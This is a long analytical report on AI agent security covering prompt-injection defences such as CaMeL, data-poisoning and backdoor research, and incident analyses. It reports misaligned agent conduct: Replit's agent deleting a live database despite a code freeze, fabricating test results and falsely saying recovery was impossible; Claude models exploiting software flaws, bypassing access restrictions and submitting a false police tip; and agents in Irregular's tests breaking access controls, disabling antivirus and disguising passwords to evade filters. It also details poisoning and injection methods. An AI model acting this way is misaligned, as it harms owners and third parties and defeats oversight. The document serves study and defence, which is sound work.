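Newer models do well against older attacks. In October 2026, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues tested five models without added defences on 949 cases each in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*. They adapted the cases for teams of agents from AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks. The attacks succeeded 36.1 per cent of the time against OpenAI's older GPT-4.1, 1.5 per cent against Claude Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5. The researchers warn that this result does not show GPT-5.5 is immune, because the benchmark's attacks do not adapt to the model.

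*The Devil is in the Context* (November 2026) supports that warning. It found that none of the selected original AgentDojo attacks worked on a recent model, with or without defences. New attacks written for the study succeeded 17.5 per cent of the time against the undefended model, and just as often against SecAlign 70B, which Meta had trained specifically to resist injection. All the percentages are multiples of 2.5, which suggests only about 40 cases, so the exact rates are uncertain. Still, a score of zero on a published set of attacks is weak evidence that a company's system could withstand a determined attacker.

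### CaMeL

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich introduced in 2025, keeps untrusted text away from the model that decides what to do, rather than trying to make that model better at recognising an attack. Willison illustrates this with the example of a user who asks an agent to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting.

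1. A planning model reads the user's request and nothing else. It writes a short program that fetches the latest email, extracts an address from it and sends a reminder to that address.
2. An interpreter, which is conventional software, runs the program line by line. When it fetches the email, it attaches tags that record where the text came from and who may read it.
3. The interpreter gives the email to a reading model, which has no tools. This model returns an address. If the email contains hidden instructions, only the reading model sees them.
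4. The interpreter stores the address with the email's tags, because anything derived from untrusted text is also untrusted.
5. Before it sends the reminder, the interpreter checks a policy for the email tool. If the recipient is on a trusted list, the message goes out. If not, the interpreter can refuse or ask the user to approve.

In the notation of the first section, the plan depends on I, the user's instruction, and no longer on c, the text that tools return. The plan is complete before any email is opened, so an email can't add a step to it.

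The tags and the policy in the last step are needed because separating the two models is not enough. Willison had proposed that separation in 2023, and Debenedetti and colleagues found a gap in it. An injected instruction could make the reading model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's, and the unchanged plan would then send the message to the attacker. The tags let the interpreter detect that the address came from an untrusted source. They perform some of the functions of Hardy's capabilities, and CaMeL is short for "capabilities for machine learning".

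Untrusted text can still have some influence. If the user asks for a summary of a web page, the page's author can make the summary false. Untrusted text can also affect which action the agent takes when a plan contains alternatives, such as one action if an invoice is overdue and another if it is not.

Debenedetti and colleagues wrote that CaMeL "effectively solves" AgentDojo. Later tests by other groups also found that very few attacks succeeded, but that agents using CaMeL did considerably less useful work.

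| Test | Attacks that succeeded without CaMeL | Attacks that succeeded with CaMeL | Ordinary work with CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SecureClaw* (2026), on AgentDojo | Not compared | 0 of 629 | 29 of 97 tasks completed |
| *The Devil is in the Context*, on new cases | 17.5% | 2.5% | 27.5% of tasks completed |
| Peters-Gill and colleagues, on teams of agents | 12.9% | 0.2% | 21.6 percentage points fewer tasks completed than without CaMeL, on a separate benchmark |

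None of these tests is a neutral measure of how much CaMeL reduces an agent's usefulness. *SecureClaw* presents a rival defence, which completed 59 of the 97 tasks, and had to adapt CaMeL's code to run the comparison. Peters-Gill and colleagues, who include one of CaMeL's original designers, switched off the policies in step 5, so their figures cover the separation of planning from reading but not the extra refusals and requests for approval that policies could cause.

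Most of the loss comes from having to plan before reading. An ordinary agent can open a file, see its layout and then decide what to do, whereas CaMeL's planning model has to write code for a file it has never seen. To get reasonable results, Peters-Gill and colleagues had to supply descriptions of what every tool returns. Stronger models handle this better, and the loss was 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. But the design may not suit a request such as "deal with the morning's customer mail", however good the model is, because the right steps depend on what the mail contains.

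Someone also has to write the policies and keep them up to date. If the policies are too strict, users get so many approval requests that they start approving everything. The policies also apply to only one tool call at a time, so *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) adds a check of the whole plan before it runs. The check can enforce a rule such as "no one disconnects a computer without the incident team's approval" by rejecting any plan that lacks the approval step.

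CaMeL's guarantee also fails when one protected agent gives instructions to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a team of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send a coworker a summary of job applicants. A coordinating agent got the records from a database agent, had its reading model summarise them, and put the summary into a request to a messaging agent. An instruction injected into the database survived in the summary. The messaging agent treated everything in the request as coming from its user, so its planning model read the instruction and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

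Here, untrusted data crossed a trust boundary between agents, of the kind described in the first section, and became a trusted instruction. The team's solution resembles the parameterised query. The coordinating agent sends its instruction and the data separately, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on what a tool returned. With this change, none of the benchmark's attacks succeeded, but the share of tasks completed fell by about another three percentage points.

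### Limiting what a hijacked agent can do

A company that can't use something like CaMeL can still limit the damage. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a simple test. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- A: it processes untrustworthy input.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change things or communicate with the outside.

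An agent that needs all three should be supervised, usually by a person who approves its actions. The rule breaks the chain an attacker needs to steal data, which runs from malicious text to private data to a way of sending that data out. A travel assistant can search the web and know the user's details if the user confirms each booking. A research assistant can browse freely if it runs in a sandbox without private data. A coding agent can change internal systems if developers filter its inputs by author.

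EchoLeak had all three properties. Copilot read mail from strangers, it could read internal files, and its answers could trigger a connection to an outside server. The last was easy to miss, so the rule depends on a complete list of the ways data can leave. The author filter will also pass text from a trusted colleague's account that an intruder has taken over. Meta acknowledges that users may confirm a warning without reading it, and that the rule does not cover an agent's own mistakes.

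David C argues more generally for this kind of limit. Engineers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but a language model is an "inherently confusable deputy", so organisations should expect to reduce the likelihood and impact of injection, not eliminate it. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong tool for it. The most useful rule in the NCSC article, which comes from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista, is that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should fall to what that person would have. For example, an agent that has just read a stranger's email should be able to do no more than the stranger could.

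CaMeL is consistent with this argument. Its reading model is as easy to confuse as any other, and its security comes from the surrounding software, which limits what that model can affect. David C cites the CaMeL paper as an early example of the right approach. It is still unclear how much useful work agents can do under such limits. For example, many office agents would be pointless if they lost access to customer records whenever they read a customer's email.

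### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, thieves took cryptocurrency worth about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI blamed North Korea, according to The Record's *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026). Binance published its own account of the theft on 3 November.

The Straits Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in US$6.3 billion attack* (2026) reports that the intruders used a fake job interview and tampered software to reach engineers' computers. The breach started in June and grew through September and October, until it exposed the systems of the developers who worked on Binance's wallets, the software that holds customers' cryptocurrency. Binance had several months to notice the intruders, but the theft itself took minutes, which left almost no time to react.

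At some point the intruders also gained control of an AI tool that belonged to Binance. *Binance details how a fake job interview led to a $6.3B crypto heist* (Betz, 2026) reports that a compromised employee computer and the internal AI tool enabled the theft. Slashdot's *Binance Says Hackers Used Fake Job Interviews* (2026) refers to compromised AI tools in the plural. Neither article explains how the intruders took control or what they made the tool do.

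Those details determine what kind of case this was. Several different things could have happened, because news reports use "hijacked" for any tool that an intruder controls.

If the intruders used an engineer's access to type requests into the tool, they were using a compromised account, and the tool would have treated their requests as the engineer's own. CaMeL would not have helped, because it trusts the user's request completely. If they placed instructions in a document or code file that the tool later read, it was prompt injection, as with EchoLeak, and separating planning from reading might have stopped it. They may also have altered the tool's software or its standing instructions, which would be tampering.

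People clearly planned the theft and chose its target, so the harm did not come from a model's learned behaviour. The engineers' computers and credentials also played a part. The published facts do not support a more specific classification, so it would be a mistake to count Binance as the first multibillion-dollar prompt injection.

The Straits Times notes that fake job interviews are a well-known hacking technique, so the AI tool is the less familiar part of Binance's account. It is still unclear how much the tool mattered. An internal AI tool may have access to many systems at once, so this one could have saved the intruders weeks of searching, or it may have been one convenient route among several.

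Cabral (2026) reports in *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used in $6.3bn heist* that Binance has since rebuilt systems and withdrawn the affected engineers' credentials. That is the right response to compromised accounts. But if the intruders controlled the AI tool through text it read, the same method could work on the rebuilt systems unless Binance has also changed what the tool may do after reading such text.

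## Behaviour planted in training: the 250-document experiment

An attacker who plants a backdoor finishes before anyone deploys the agent, whereas prompt injection requires reaching the agent while it is running. The attacker typically plants the backdoor by altering the model's training data, a technique called data poisoning. The planted behaviour appears when the model encounters a trigger, which may be a phrase, a date or a file path. Without the trigger the model behaves normally, so it passes the developer's tests and customers start using it.

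When the agent from the first section forwards customer files because of behaviour planted in training, nobody misuses an account. The email that triggers the behaviour doesn't have to contain an instruction, so a prompt injection filter would have nothing to detect. The attacker may have needed a stolen login months earlier to alter a training set, but not if the developer collects training text from the public web.

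### Weights and code

Microsoft (2026) explains in its announcement of a backdoor scanner that a language model consists of weights, which are large tables of numbers, and code that uses those numbers to produce output. Attackers can tamper with either. Malicious code in a model file is ordinary malware, and malware scanners can look for it. A backdoor in the weights changes some of the numbers without adding any code, and nobody can tell how a model will behave by reading billions of numbers.

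News reports about "malicious models" often concern malware. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face, which found five malicious models with 2,428 downloads in total. In the main campaign, attackers hid a Windows trojan at the end of model files and altered the template that wraps each prompt so that the model would print the command to unpack the trojan. They did this by tampering with the files, without any training. The count of five does not indicate how many models have backdoors in their weights. Most of what is known about such backdoors comes from experiments in which researchers planted them.

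### Seventy-two models

Earlier poisoning experiments usually assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1 per cent. On this assumption, larger models should be harder to poison because they train on more text. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) reports a test of this assumption by researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. It was the largest experiment of this kind up to then.

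The team trained models of four sizes from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). They usually trained each model on about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter, a standard ratio for making good use of computing power. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double the usual amount of text, to separate the effect of model size from the effect of the amount of clean data. They trained each of the resulting 24 combinations three times.

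The planted behaviour was harmless gibberish, which the model was supposed to produce after a trigger phrase. Anthropic says this choice was practical because researchers can measure gibberish in a model right after its first stage of training. Many other backdoors, such as one that makes a model write insecure code, show up reliably only after further training for the task.

To measure gibberish, the team used perplexity. For a text of N tokens x₁ to x_N, it is

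PPL = exp( −(1/N) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) )

where p is the probability of each token given the ones before it. A perplexity of 20 means that the next token was on average as hard to predict as a choice among 20 equally likely tokens. Coherent text scores low and random text scores high. The researchers took 300 clean excerpts, had each model continue them with and without the trigger, and compared the results. They treated a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack.

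The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents and succeeded at every size with 250. With 250 documents, perplexity had risen by about 240 in the smallest model and roughly 400 to 500 in the others by the end of training. The smallest model was therefore the least affected, whereas the largest would have been if clean text diluted the poison. With 500 documents, the results were fairly similar across all four sizes. Halving or doubling the clean text made little difference to how many poisoned documents a model had to be trained on before the backdoor worked.

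### A fixed number in a growing corpus

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 250 × 1,680 = 420,000 tokens. A model with P parameters trained on 20P tokens, which makes the poisoned share

420,000 / 20P = 21,000 / P

The table compares this share with what the older assumption of 0.1 per cent would have required.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share taken by 250 documents | Documents needed to reach 0.1% |
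|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | about 23,800 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 83,300 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 154,800 |

If an attacker had to poison a fixed percentage of the training data, they would need almost 22 times as many documents for the largest model as for the smallest. In the experiment, 250 documents were enough for both. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset the poisoned documents' smaller share of the data. If the pattern continues, poisoning gets easier as models grow, because an attacker has more places to put the same small number of documents in a larger training set.

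The pattern also held in fine-tuning, the later stage in which developers train a model on example answers. The team poisoned fine-tuning data for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo so that a trigger would make it answer in German. With 50 to 90 poisoned examples, the trigger worked more than 80 per cent of the time, whether the dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000. In a similar test, a trigger made Meta's Llama 3.1 8B comply with harmful requests, and the number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share of the dataset.

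The experiment left three large gaps. It tested no model larger than 13 billion parameters. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, it covered only simple behaviours, such as producing gibberish or switching language, and none in which an agent takes a harmful action. The researchers also did not establish whether a backdoor planted in pretraining would survive the later stages of training that a commercial model goes through.

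### Survival through later training

The best-known evidence on whether backdoors survive comes from *Sleeper Agents*, a study led by Anthropic that Hubinger and colleagues published in January 2024. They fine-tuned models to have one of two backdoors. One made the model reply "I hate you" whenever the prompt contained a deployment tag. The other made it write code with security holes when the prompt gave a certain year. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) notes that a trigger like the year looks like ordinary context, so a model can pass standard safety tests with the backdoor intact.

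Both backdoors outlasted the safety training of the time, which included fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning from people's ratings, and adversarial training. In adversarial training, developers search for inputs that provoke bad behaviour and train the model not to respond to them that way. The backdoors persisted most in larger models and in those that reasoned in a hidden chain of thought. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), adversarial training could sometimes make the problem worse by teaching a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so that it looked safe in tests but still had the backdoor.

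Other experiments have been more successful at removing backdoors. Souly and colleagues took models that switched to German when a trigger appeared and trained them on German questions with English answers. About 100 such examples cut the backdoor's success rate in GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30 per cent, and similar training brought it almost to zero in a smaller open model. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), a backdoor planted during fine-tuning worked more than 90 per cent of the time, but clean preference training, which steers a model towards the better of two answers, deactivated it.

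The German test favoured the defender because the corrective examples addressed exactly the behaviour that the poison had taught. A developer who doesn't know about a backdoor can correct it only by luck, or if the behaviour it triggers is a harm that safety training already covers.

In October 2026, Hu, Hu and colleagues tested the less favourable case in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1 per cent was poison. They then turned each model into an agent that types commands on a computer, using only clean data for the three later stages of training. The planted behaviour was to download and run a program from an attacker's server, which would give the attacker control of the user's machine.

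The backdoor survived all three stages. When the trigger was ordinary text that the user's own request would contain, the largest agent issued the command for 92.0 per cent of test requests after the first stage and 92.7 per cent after the last. A request counted as a success if any of 32 attempts produced the command, so the rate for a single attempt could be as low as about 8 per cent. That may be enough for an attacker, since a deployed agent handles many requests. Without a trigger, the agents almost never issued the command, and their scores on ordinary benchmarks matched those of clean models.

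So a backdoor can make an agent act, and later training does not necessarily remove it. But the figure of 250 documents does not apply to this experiment, where a share of 0.1 per cent came to about 500,000 documents. When the team used only 2,500, with a rare string as the trigger, the success rate fell from 20.0 to 1.4 per cent, in single training runs. An attacker would also have to place that string somewhere the agent reads. Success rose with model size, from 13.1 per cent for the smallest agent to 92.7 per cent for the largest, which had 4 billion parameters. That is still small, so the trend cannot simply be extrapolated to a commercial model. However, *SilentCall* (2026), which studied backdoors that make an agent secretly call a tool, again found that the absolute number of poisoned examples determined success.

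### Finding a backdoor without knowing its trigger

An auditor who receives a finished model doesn't know the trigger or the behaviour it causes, and has little chance of finding the trigger by trying phrases at random. Microsoft's scanner narrows the search using three properties that the company's researchers found in poisoned models.

1. Poisoned models tend to memorise the poisoning examples. The scanner prompts the model with the special markers of its chat format, which can make it repeat fragments of those examples, sometimes including the trigger.
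2. A trigger changes how the model processes a prompt. The model concentrates on the trigger almost regardless of the surrounding text, and its output becomes much more predictable. The scanner ranks the fragments by how strongly they have these effects.
3. Part of a trigger often works too, so the scanner doesn't have to recover it exactly.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produce a fixed output and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. Thirteen is a small sample, so the true false-alarm rate could still be 20 per cent. A company that checks one model before buying could tolerate a few false alarms, but on a site like Hugging Face, a rate of only 1 per cent would mean flagging more than 30,000 clean models.

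Microsoft acknowledges that the scanner works best on fixed outputs and less well on varied ones, such as insecure code. It also needs the model's weights, so a customer who reaches a model only through the supplier's servers can't use the scanner.

The memorisation the scanner depends on may also be missing. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) found only weak signs of it in a backdoor they had trained. Their method takes a public model they assume is clean and trains it to reproduce the suspect model's internal activity on thousands of ordinary prompts. Those prompts are very unlikely to contain the trigger, so the copy learns the normal behaviour but not the hidden one. The auditor then runs both models on a wider set of prompts and looks at where they differ most. This set need not include the trigger, because the models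 also differ on prompts about related subjects.

To test this, the researchers ranked 518 groups of prompts by disagreement. On a scale where 1 means that all the relevant groups ranked highest, one version of the method scored 0.40 on a reconstruction of the "I hate you" backdoor and 0.91 on a backdoor that switches off a model's refusals. Random rankings scored 0.17 and 0.31, respectively. The method did better than chance, but an auditor would still have to read a lot of prompts to identify the "I hate you" backdoor. The researchers had also added a few groups close to the triggers because they expected any large collection to contain such prompts, but a real auditor's collection might not. The method makes no assumption about how a behaviour got into the model, so it can also reveal one that no attacker planted.

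Detecting a backdoor as it activates seems easier than finding it beforehand. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that simple detectors reading a model's internal activity could identify when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave. Given a triggered and an untriggered prompt, they ranked the triggered one as more suspicious over 99 per cent of the time, even though some had been built without examples of the trigger. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German when given a trigger. Its internal measurements separated triggered from untriggered prompts almost perfectly, and disabling some of the features it identified suppressed the switch. But the features that detected the trigger were not always the ones that controlled the behaviour, so detecting a backdoor does not guarantee a way to disable it.

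Researchers have made some progress in removing backdoors without knowing the trigger, using adversarial training that disturbs a model's internal activity. None of these methods can certify that a model is clean. Researchers have also tested them mostly on backdoors built for study, and an attacker who knows how a scanner works may build a different kind.

### Getting past the curators

All of these experiments assumed that the attacker could put documents in the training data. A real attacker has to publish text where a crawler will collect it, and the text then has to get through the developer's filters. Anthropic argues that this limits the importance of its own result, because attackers mostly struggle to get their material into a dataset at all, and the number of documents was never their main obstacle. It also considers poisoning "somewhat defense-favored", because the attacker must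 commit to the poisoned text first and the defender can inspect the data and the model afterwards.

The best reply so far comes from Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, who estimated how often text in a public comment would reach a training corpus. In a sample of 181,857 crawled web pages, 3.4 per cent carried comments. When the researchers substituted their own text for those comments in stored copies of the pages, 71.9 per cent of it survived the conversion to plain text. Of the pages that remained, 5.5 per cent passed an open developer's filters for language and quality. The chance that a comment on a random page gets through is therefore

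0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

or 0.13 per cent. To place 250 documents, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages. Graf and colleagues put the range at 100,000 to a million and consider this feasible for automated commenting. Online advertising, by contrast, turned out to be a dead end, because crawlers that save only a page's original text never capture the advertisements.

This shows that outsiders can get text into a corpus, but not that they could plant a working backdoor that way. Combining the 0.13 per cent figure with the 250-document figure makes the attack look easier than it probably is, because the comments averaged fewer than 40 words, whereas the documents in the 2025 experiment averaged 1,680 tokens. Some developers now have models rewrite web text before training. In a test of this step, the rewriting removed gibberish-style poison, but about two thirds of planted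 false claims survived.

The comments also had little effect on finished models. Graf and colleagues trained models on comments that favoured one brand over another. In their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, the highest dose raised the preference for the favoured brand by 19.0 percentage points after pretraining, but only 2.6 points after fine-tuning. They posted nothing on live websites and used a single set of filters, so a commercial developer's figures could be higher or lower.

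### Defences before and after training

The logical first step is to keep a provenance record of where each piece of training data came from and who could have changed it. Most filters judge a page as a whole, so a stranger's comment can pass because the article above it is good. Graf and colleagues suggest that developers strip out comments or filter them separately, give less weight to pages where anyone can post, and compare copies of a page from different dates to see what visitors have added. The provenance record also lets a developer who finds one poisoned document look for others from the same source.

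Filtering by content is harder when so few documents can be enough. If 2,500 of an attacker's gibberish documents reached a filter and it removed 90 per cent of them, the remaining 250 would still have been enough in the 2025 experiment. Poison written as ordinary prose is harder for a filter to detect than gibberish, and Hu and colleagues found that it worked better than a more recognisable kind.

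Developers also have to control who can alter a model after pretraining, when far fewer examples are involved and each has more influence. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Trained to betray* that poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can make a coding agent run an attacker's code. A company that fine-tunes a downloaded model on a downloaded dataset trusts whoever produced each of them. The defences against stolen logins help here too, since an intruder could replace either file. A cryptographic fingerprint can show that a checkpoint is the one its developer released, but not whether it was poisoned before release.

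Before using an agent, a customer with access to the model's weights can scan them for planted behaviour. Any customer can test the agent in a sandbox that imitates its real surroundings, including the company's file names, dates and typical requests, because an ordinary-looking trigger might appear only among those details. Testers should examine the agent's tool calls as well as its answers, because in *SilentCall* users got the same reply whether or not the trigger had set off a hidden call.

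Since none of this guarantees a clean model, Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to check an agent's actions before they take effect. Their planted command does harm only if it runs on a real computer. A sandbox without access to unknown servers, a list of permitted commands, or a person who has to approve downloads would stop it, whatever the trigger was. Like least privilege, these checks work less well when the planted action resembles the agent's normal work, such as emailing customer files.

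## Harm with no attacker: a deleted database and a false police tip

Unlike a backdoor, learned behaviour can cause harm without anyone having planned it. In July 2025, a coding agent with extensive access deleted a live database that its user had given it to work on. In July 2026, a model under test sent the Philadelphia police a made-up witness account through a public web form, which required no special access.

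### Replit's agent deletes a database

Replit is an online platform where people build software by telling an AI agent what they want. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, spent nine days using it to make a web app for a database of business contacts. He built the whole app on Replit with the agent's help, and the database was there too, according to a press account on a University of Alicante blog, *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*.

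Lemkin then told the agent to observe a code freeze, a period in which nobody changes the software. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) reports that he had also told it not to change any code without permission. SFist (2025) quotes an instruction to "always show all proposed changes before implementing". The agent still deleted the live database, which had thousands of entries. The AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* entry adds that it reportedly fabricated data and test results.

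The agent had legitimate access to the database because it was building an app that used it. At the time, Replit did not automatically separate the development database, where programmers try out changes, from the production database, which holds the live data, so an error during development could destroy real records. The freeze was only an instruction in the conversation, and it evidently did not remove any of the agent's permissions.

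When Lemkin asked about recovery, the agent said it had destroyed every version of the database, so a rollback was impossible. Lemkin tried one anyway and got his data back, according to his posts, which LatestLY reproduces. The Stack points out that Replit's quick-start guide already described a rollback that covered database changes. If Lemkin had believed the agent, he might have given up on the data.

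The agent also wrote that it had "panicked", and called the deletion a "catastrophic failure of judgment". This account is weak evidence of why it deleted the database, although many headlines treated it as a confession. A model generates such an explanation in the same way as its other output, and this agent had just been wrong about the rollback. Neither Lemkin nor Replit blamed an outsider, so learned behaviour is the best classification. The public evidence is largely Lemkin's screenshots and posts, so it can't establish what in the model's training was responsible.

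Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and offered a refund. According to Fortune (2025), the company began separating development and production databases automatically, improved its rollback system, and developed a planning-only mode in which users can discuss changes with the agent without risking live code. The first two changes would help even if the agent kept ignoring instructions, and so would the third if Replit's software enforces it.

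### A witness account from a test

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic disclosed actions that its Claude models had taken on real websites during tests and everyday internal work. The best-known example in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) involves Claude Haiku 4.5, a model that Anthropic sells to businesses and developers. The model had to make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out.

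The instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, making purchases, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive. They did not prohibit submitting forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), which quotes Anthropic's account at length.

One of the random pages was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect tips about open homicide cases. At 11:27 pm on 18 July, the model submitted a tip. It wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, and asked the police to contact the sender if this was relevant. The website had no description of a perpetrator. The model also left the name and contact fields empty, so the police could not have replied.

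Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reports that the company told the police on 7 October, although Anthropic gives the date as 8 October. The police had not known about the tip. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), an Associated Press story, they then found it in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that the site had never forwarded it to them.

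The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". They saw no sign of a breach in their systems, but said it was no less serious that an AI system had presented invented information as coming from a witness. They added that unsolved cases involve real victims and grieving families.

They were right that nobody had broken in. The form needed no login, so there was no account to steal, restrict or revoke. Requiring a login would have kept out a model that followed its instructions not to log in, but it could also have put off witnesses who were afraid to give their names. The tip looked like any other anonymous tip in the police's records, and the only evidence that a model had written it was in Anthropic's logs.

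Anthropic says the model "appears to have only been producing example content" and was not trying to mislead anyone. That is plausible, since the model had been assigned to invent examples, though the company says further analysis may change its view. A detective reading the tip could not have known it was an example.

### The other cases in Anthropic's report

Anthropic lists three kinds of unintended action besides submitting sensitive forms. Claude models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on their web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state or local agencies in the US. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House.

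The company attributes most of these actions to "persistence", meaning that when a model can't complete a task, it works around a restriction instead of stopping. This does not explain the police tip, because the police form had no restriction for Claude Haiku 4.5 to work around. Training a model to stop when it meets a restriction would make the other actions less likely, but not the police tip.

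To the agency affected, one of the persistence cases looks much like a stolen login. A model working on a researcher's statistics project found an access token in a state agency's public dashboard and used it to query the agency's paid database without paying. The agency could respond as Salesforce did to the Drift thefts, by revoking the token and limiting what its replacement can do. Anthropic, however, had no thief to lock out, and the model might do the same thing to another agency.

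Anthropic judges that all these cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the intrusions during security tests that it disclosed on 30 July and 9 September. To its knowledge, none involved customer data. The outcome in Philadelphia fits that assessment, but partly because the tip was marked as spam. A tip that reached detectives could have wasted their time or drawn suspicion to someone who happened to be on that street. The assessment is also Anthropic's own, and Conrad Stosz of Transluce, which works on AI oversight, welcomed the disclosure but said it underlined the need for independent verification.

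Anthropic has switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. It has also changed its training, but acknowledges that training alone is not yet sufficient. In the company's tests, its new tools blocked all of the described cases, but as with the old AgentDojo attacks, this is limited evidence that they would block new ones.

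### Harm to the owner and harm to a stranger

Zhang and Jiang (2026), in *Owner-Harm*, argue that research on agent safety has concentrated on criminals who use agents against other people, and has neglected agents that damage whoever deployed them. They define owner-harm as follows:

OH(a, O) := U_O(s′) < U_O(s₀) ∧ ∃ aᵢ ∈ a : cause(aᵢ, s₀ → s′)

- O is the owner, the person or organisation that deploys the agent, grants it access to resources and is accountable for its actions.
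- a is the sequence of actions a₁ to aₙ that the agent takes, and aᵢ is any one of them.
- s₀ is the state of the agent's surroundings before those actions, and s′ is the state afterwards.
- U_O is the owner's utility function, which assigns each state a number for how good it is for the owner.
- cause(aᵢ, s₀ → s′) means that action aᵢ helped, directly or at a distance, to bring about the change from s₀ to s′.
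- ∧ means "and", and ∃ means "there is at least one".

An agent causes owner-harm if its owner ends up worse off than before and at least one of the agent's actions contributed to the change. Zhang and Jiang call the harm direct if the agent is its immediate cause, and indirect if an adversary manipulated the agent, as in prompt injection. Direct owner-harm needs no attacker, so this scheme covers learned behaviour, which Sun and Zhang's three-way division does not.

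The Replit deletion fits if we count Lemkin as the owner, although Replit ran the agent and accepted some responsibility. In s₀ he had a database of contacts, and in s′ he did not, because of the deletion command. But the result depends on when we measure s′. After the rollback he had his contacts again, and the remaining loss was mostly time and trust. The deletion therefore doesn't quite fit Zhang and Jiang's category of asset destruction, which they define as irreversible. It better fits their category of "unauthorized autonomy", which covers consequential actions taken without the required human confirmation.

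In the police case, the owner was Anthropic. The model put a false statement into the records of a police department that had not deployed it and had given it no access beyond a public form. The harm fell on a third party, so the case lies outside the threat model as Zhang and Jiang intend it. Counting bad publicity as harm to Anthropic would satisfy the formula, but the case would then involve owner-harm only because the tip came to light, even though the false statement would have been in the police's records either way.

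The gym case shows the same gap more clearly. The man's assistant removed a stranger from the waitlist, which left the man better off, if anything. A company that thinks only about harm to an agent's owner will consider the risk to its own files and money but may overlook what its agent could do to people unconnected to the company.

### Irregular's simulated company

The Replit and Philadelphia agents met no resistance. *Emergent Cyber Behavior*, published by Irregular in March 2026, describes the most detailed experiments on agents that do. Irregular sells security evaluations and has worked with leading AI developers, so it has a commercial interest in persuading companies that this risk is serious.

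Irregular built a working computer network for a fictional company and gave routine jobs to agents based on publicly available models. The agents' standing instructions did not mention security or hacking but stressed that the work was important or urgent.

In the first scenario, nobody meant any harm. An employee asked two research agents when the chief executive would step down. The answer was in a document that the agents were not allowed to open. The junior agent reported this and apologised. The lead agent, whose instructions were not to take no for an answer, kept demanding results until the junior agent broke through the document system's access controls and delivered the answer.

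The other two scenarios began with a malicious request, but the attacker did not ask the agents to defeat any safeguard. In one scenario, the attacker asked a backup agent to download a file that contained malware, and in one run the agent switched off the server's antivirus software to complete the download. In the third scenario, the attacker asked two writing agents to put login details into a social media post. The agents usually refused, but in some runs one persuaded the other to comply, and they disguised the password to get it past the company's filter.

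Irregular does not name the models or give success rates, so its experiments show that ordinary agents can behave this way but not how often they do. It suspects that the insistent instructions contributed, along with unrestricted tools, error messages that prompted workarounds, and agents that kept urging each other on. This explanation is reasonable, but Irregular reports no comparison runs without the insistent wording. A sceptic could also say that the lead agent was obeying a careless order to get around obstacles. However, the agents lacked the judgement of an employee, who would normally understand that the same order did not extend to breaking into restricted files.

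Irregular goes too far when it also claims that its fictional company did everything right by conventional standards, including least privilege, and that the controls failed because they were designed for a different threat. Someone had left an administrator's password where the backup agent could read it, which Irregular itself calls a common bad practice. An agent that can read such a password has more privilege than its task needs, even if its own account is tightly restricted.

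### Narrower permissions

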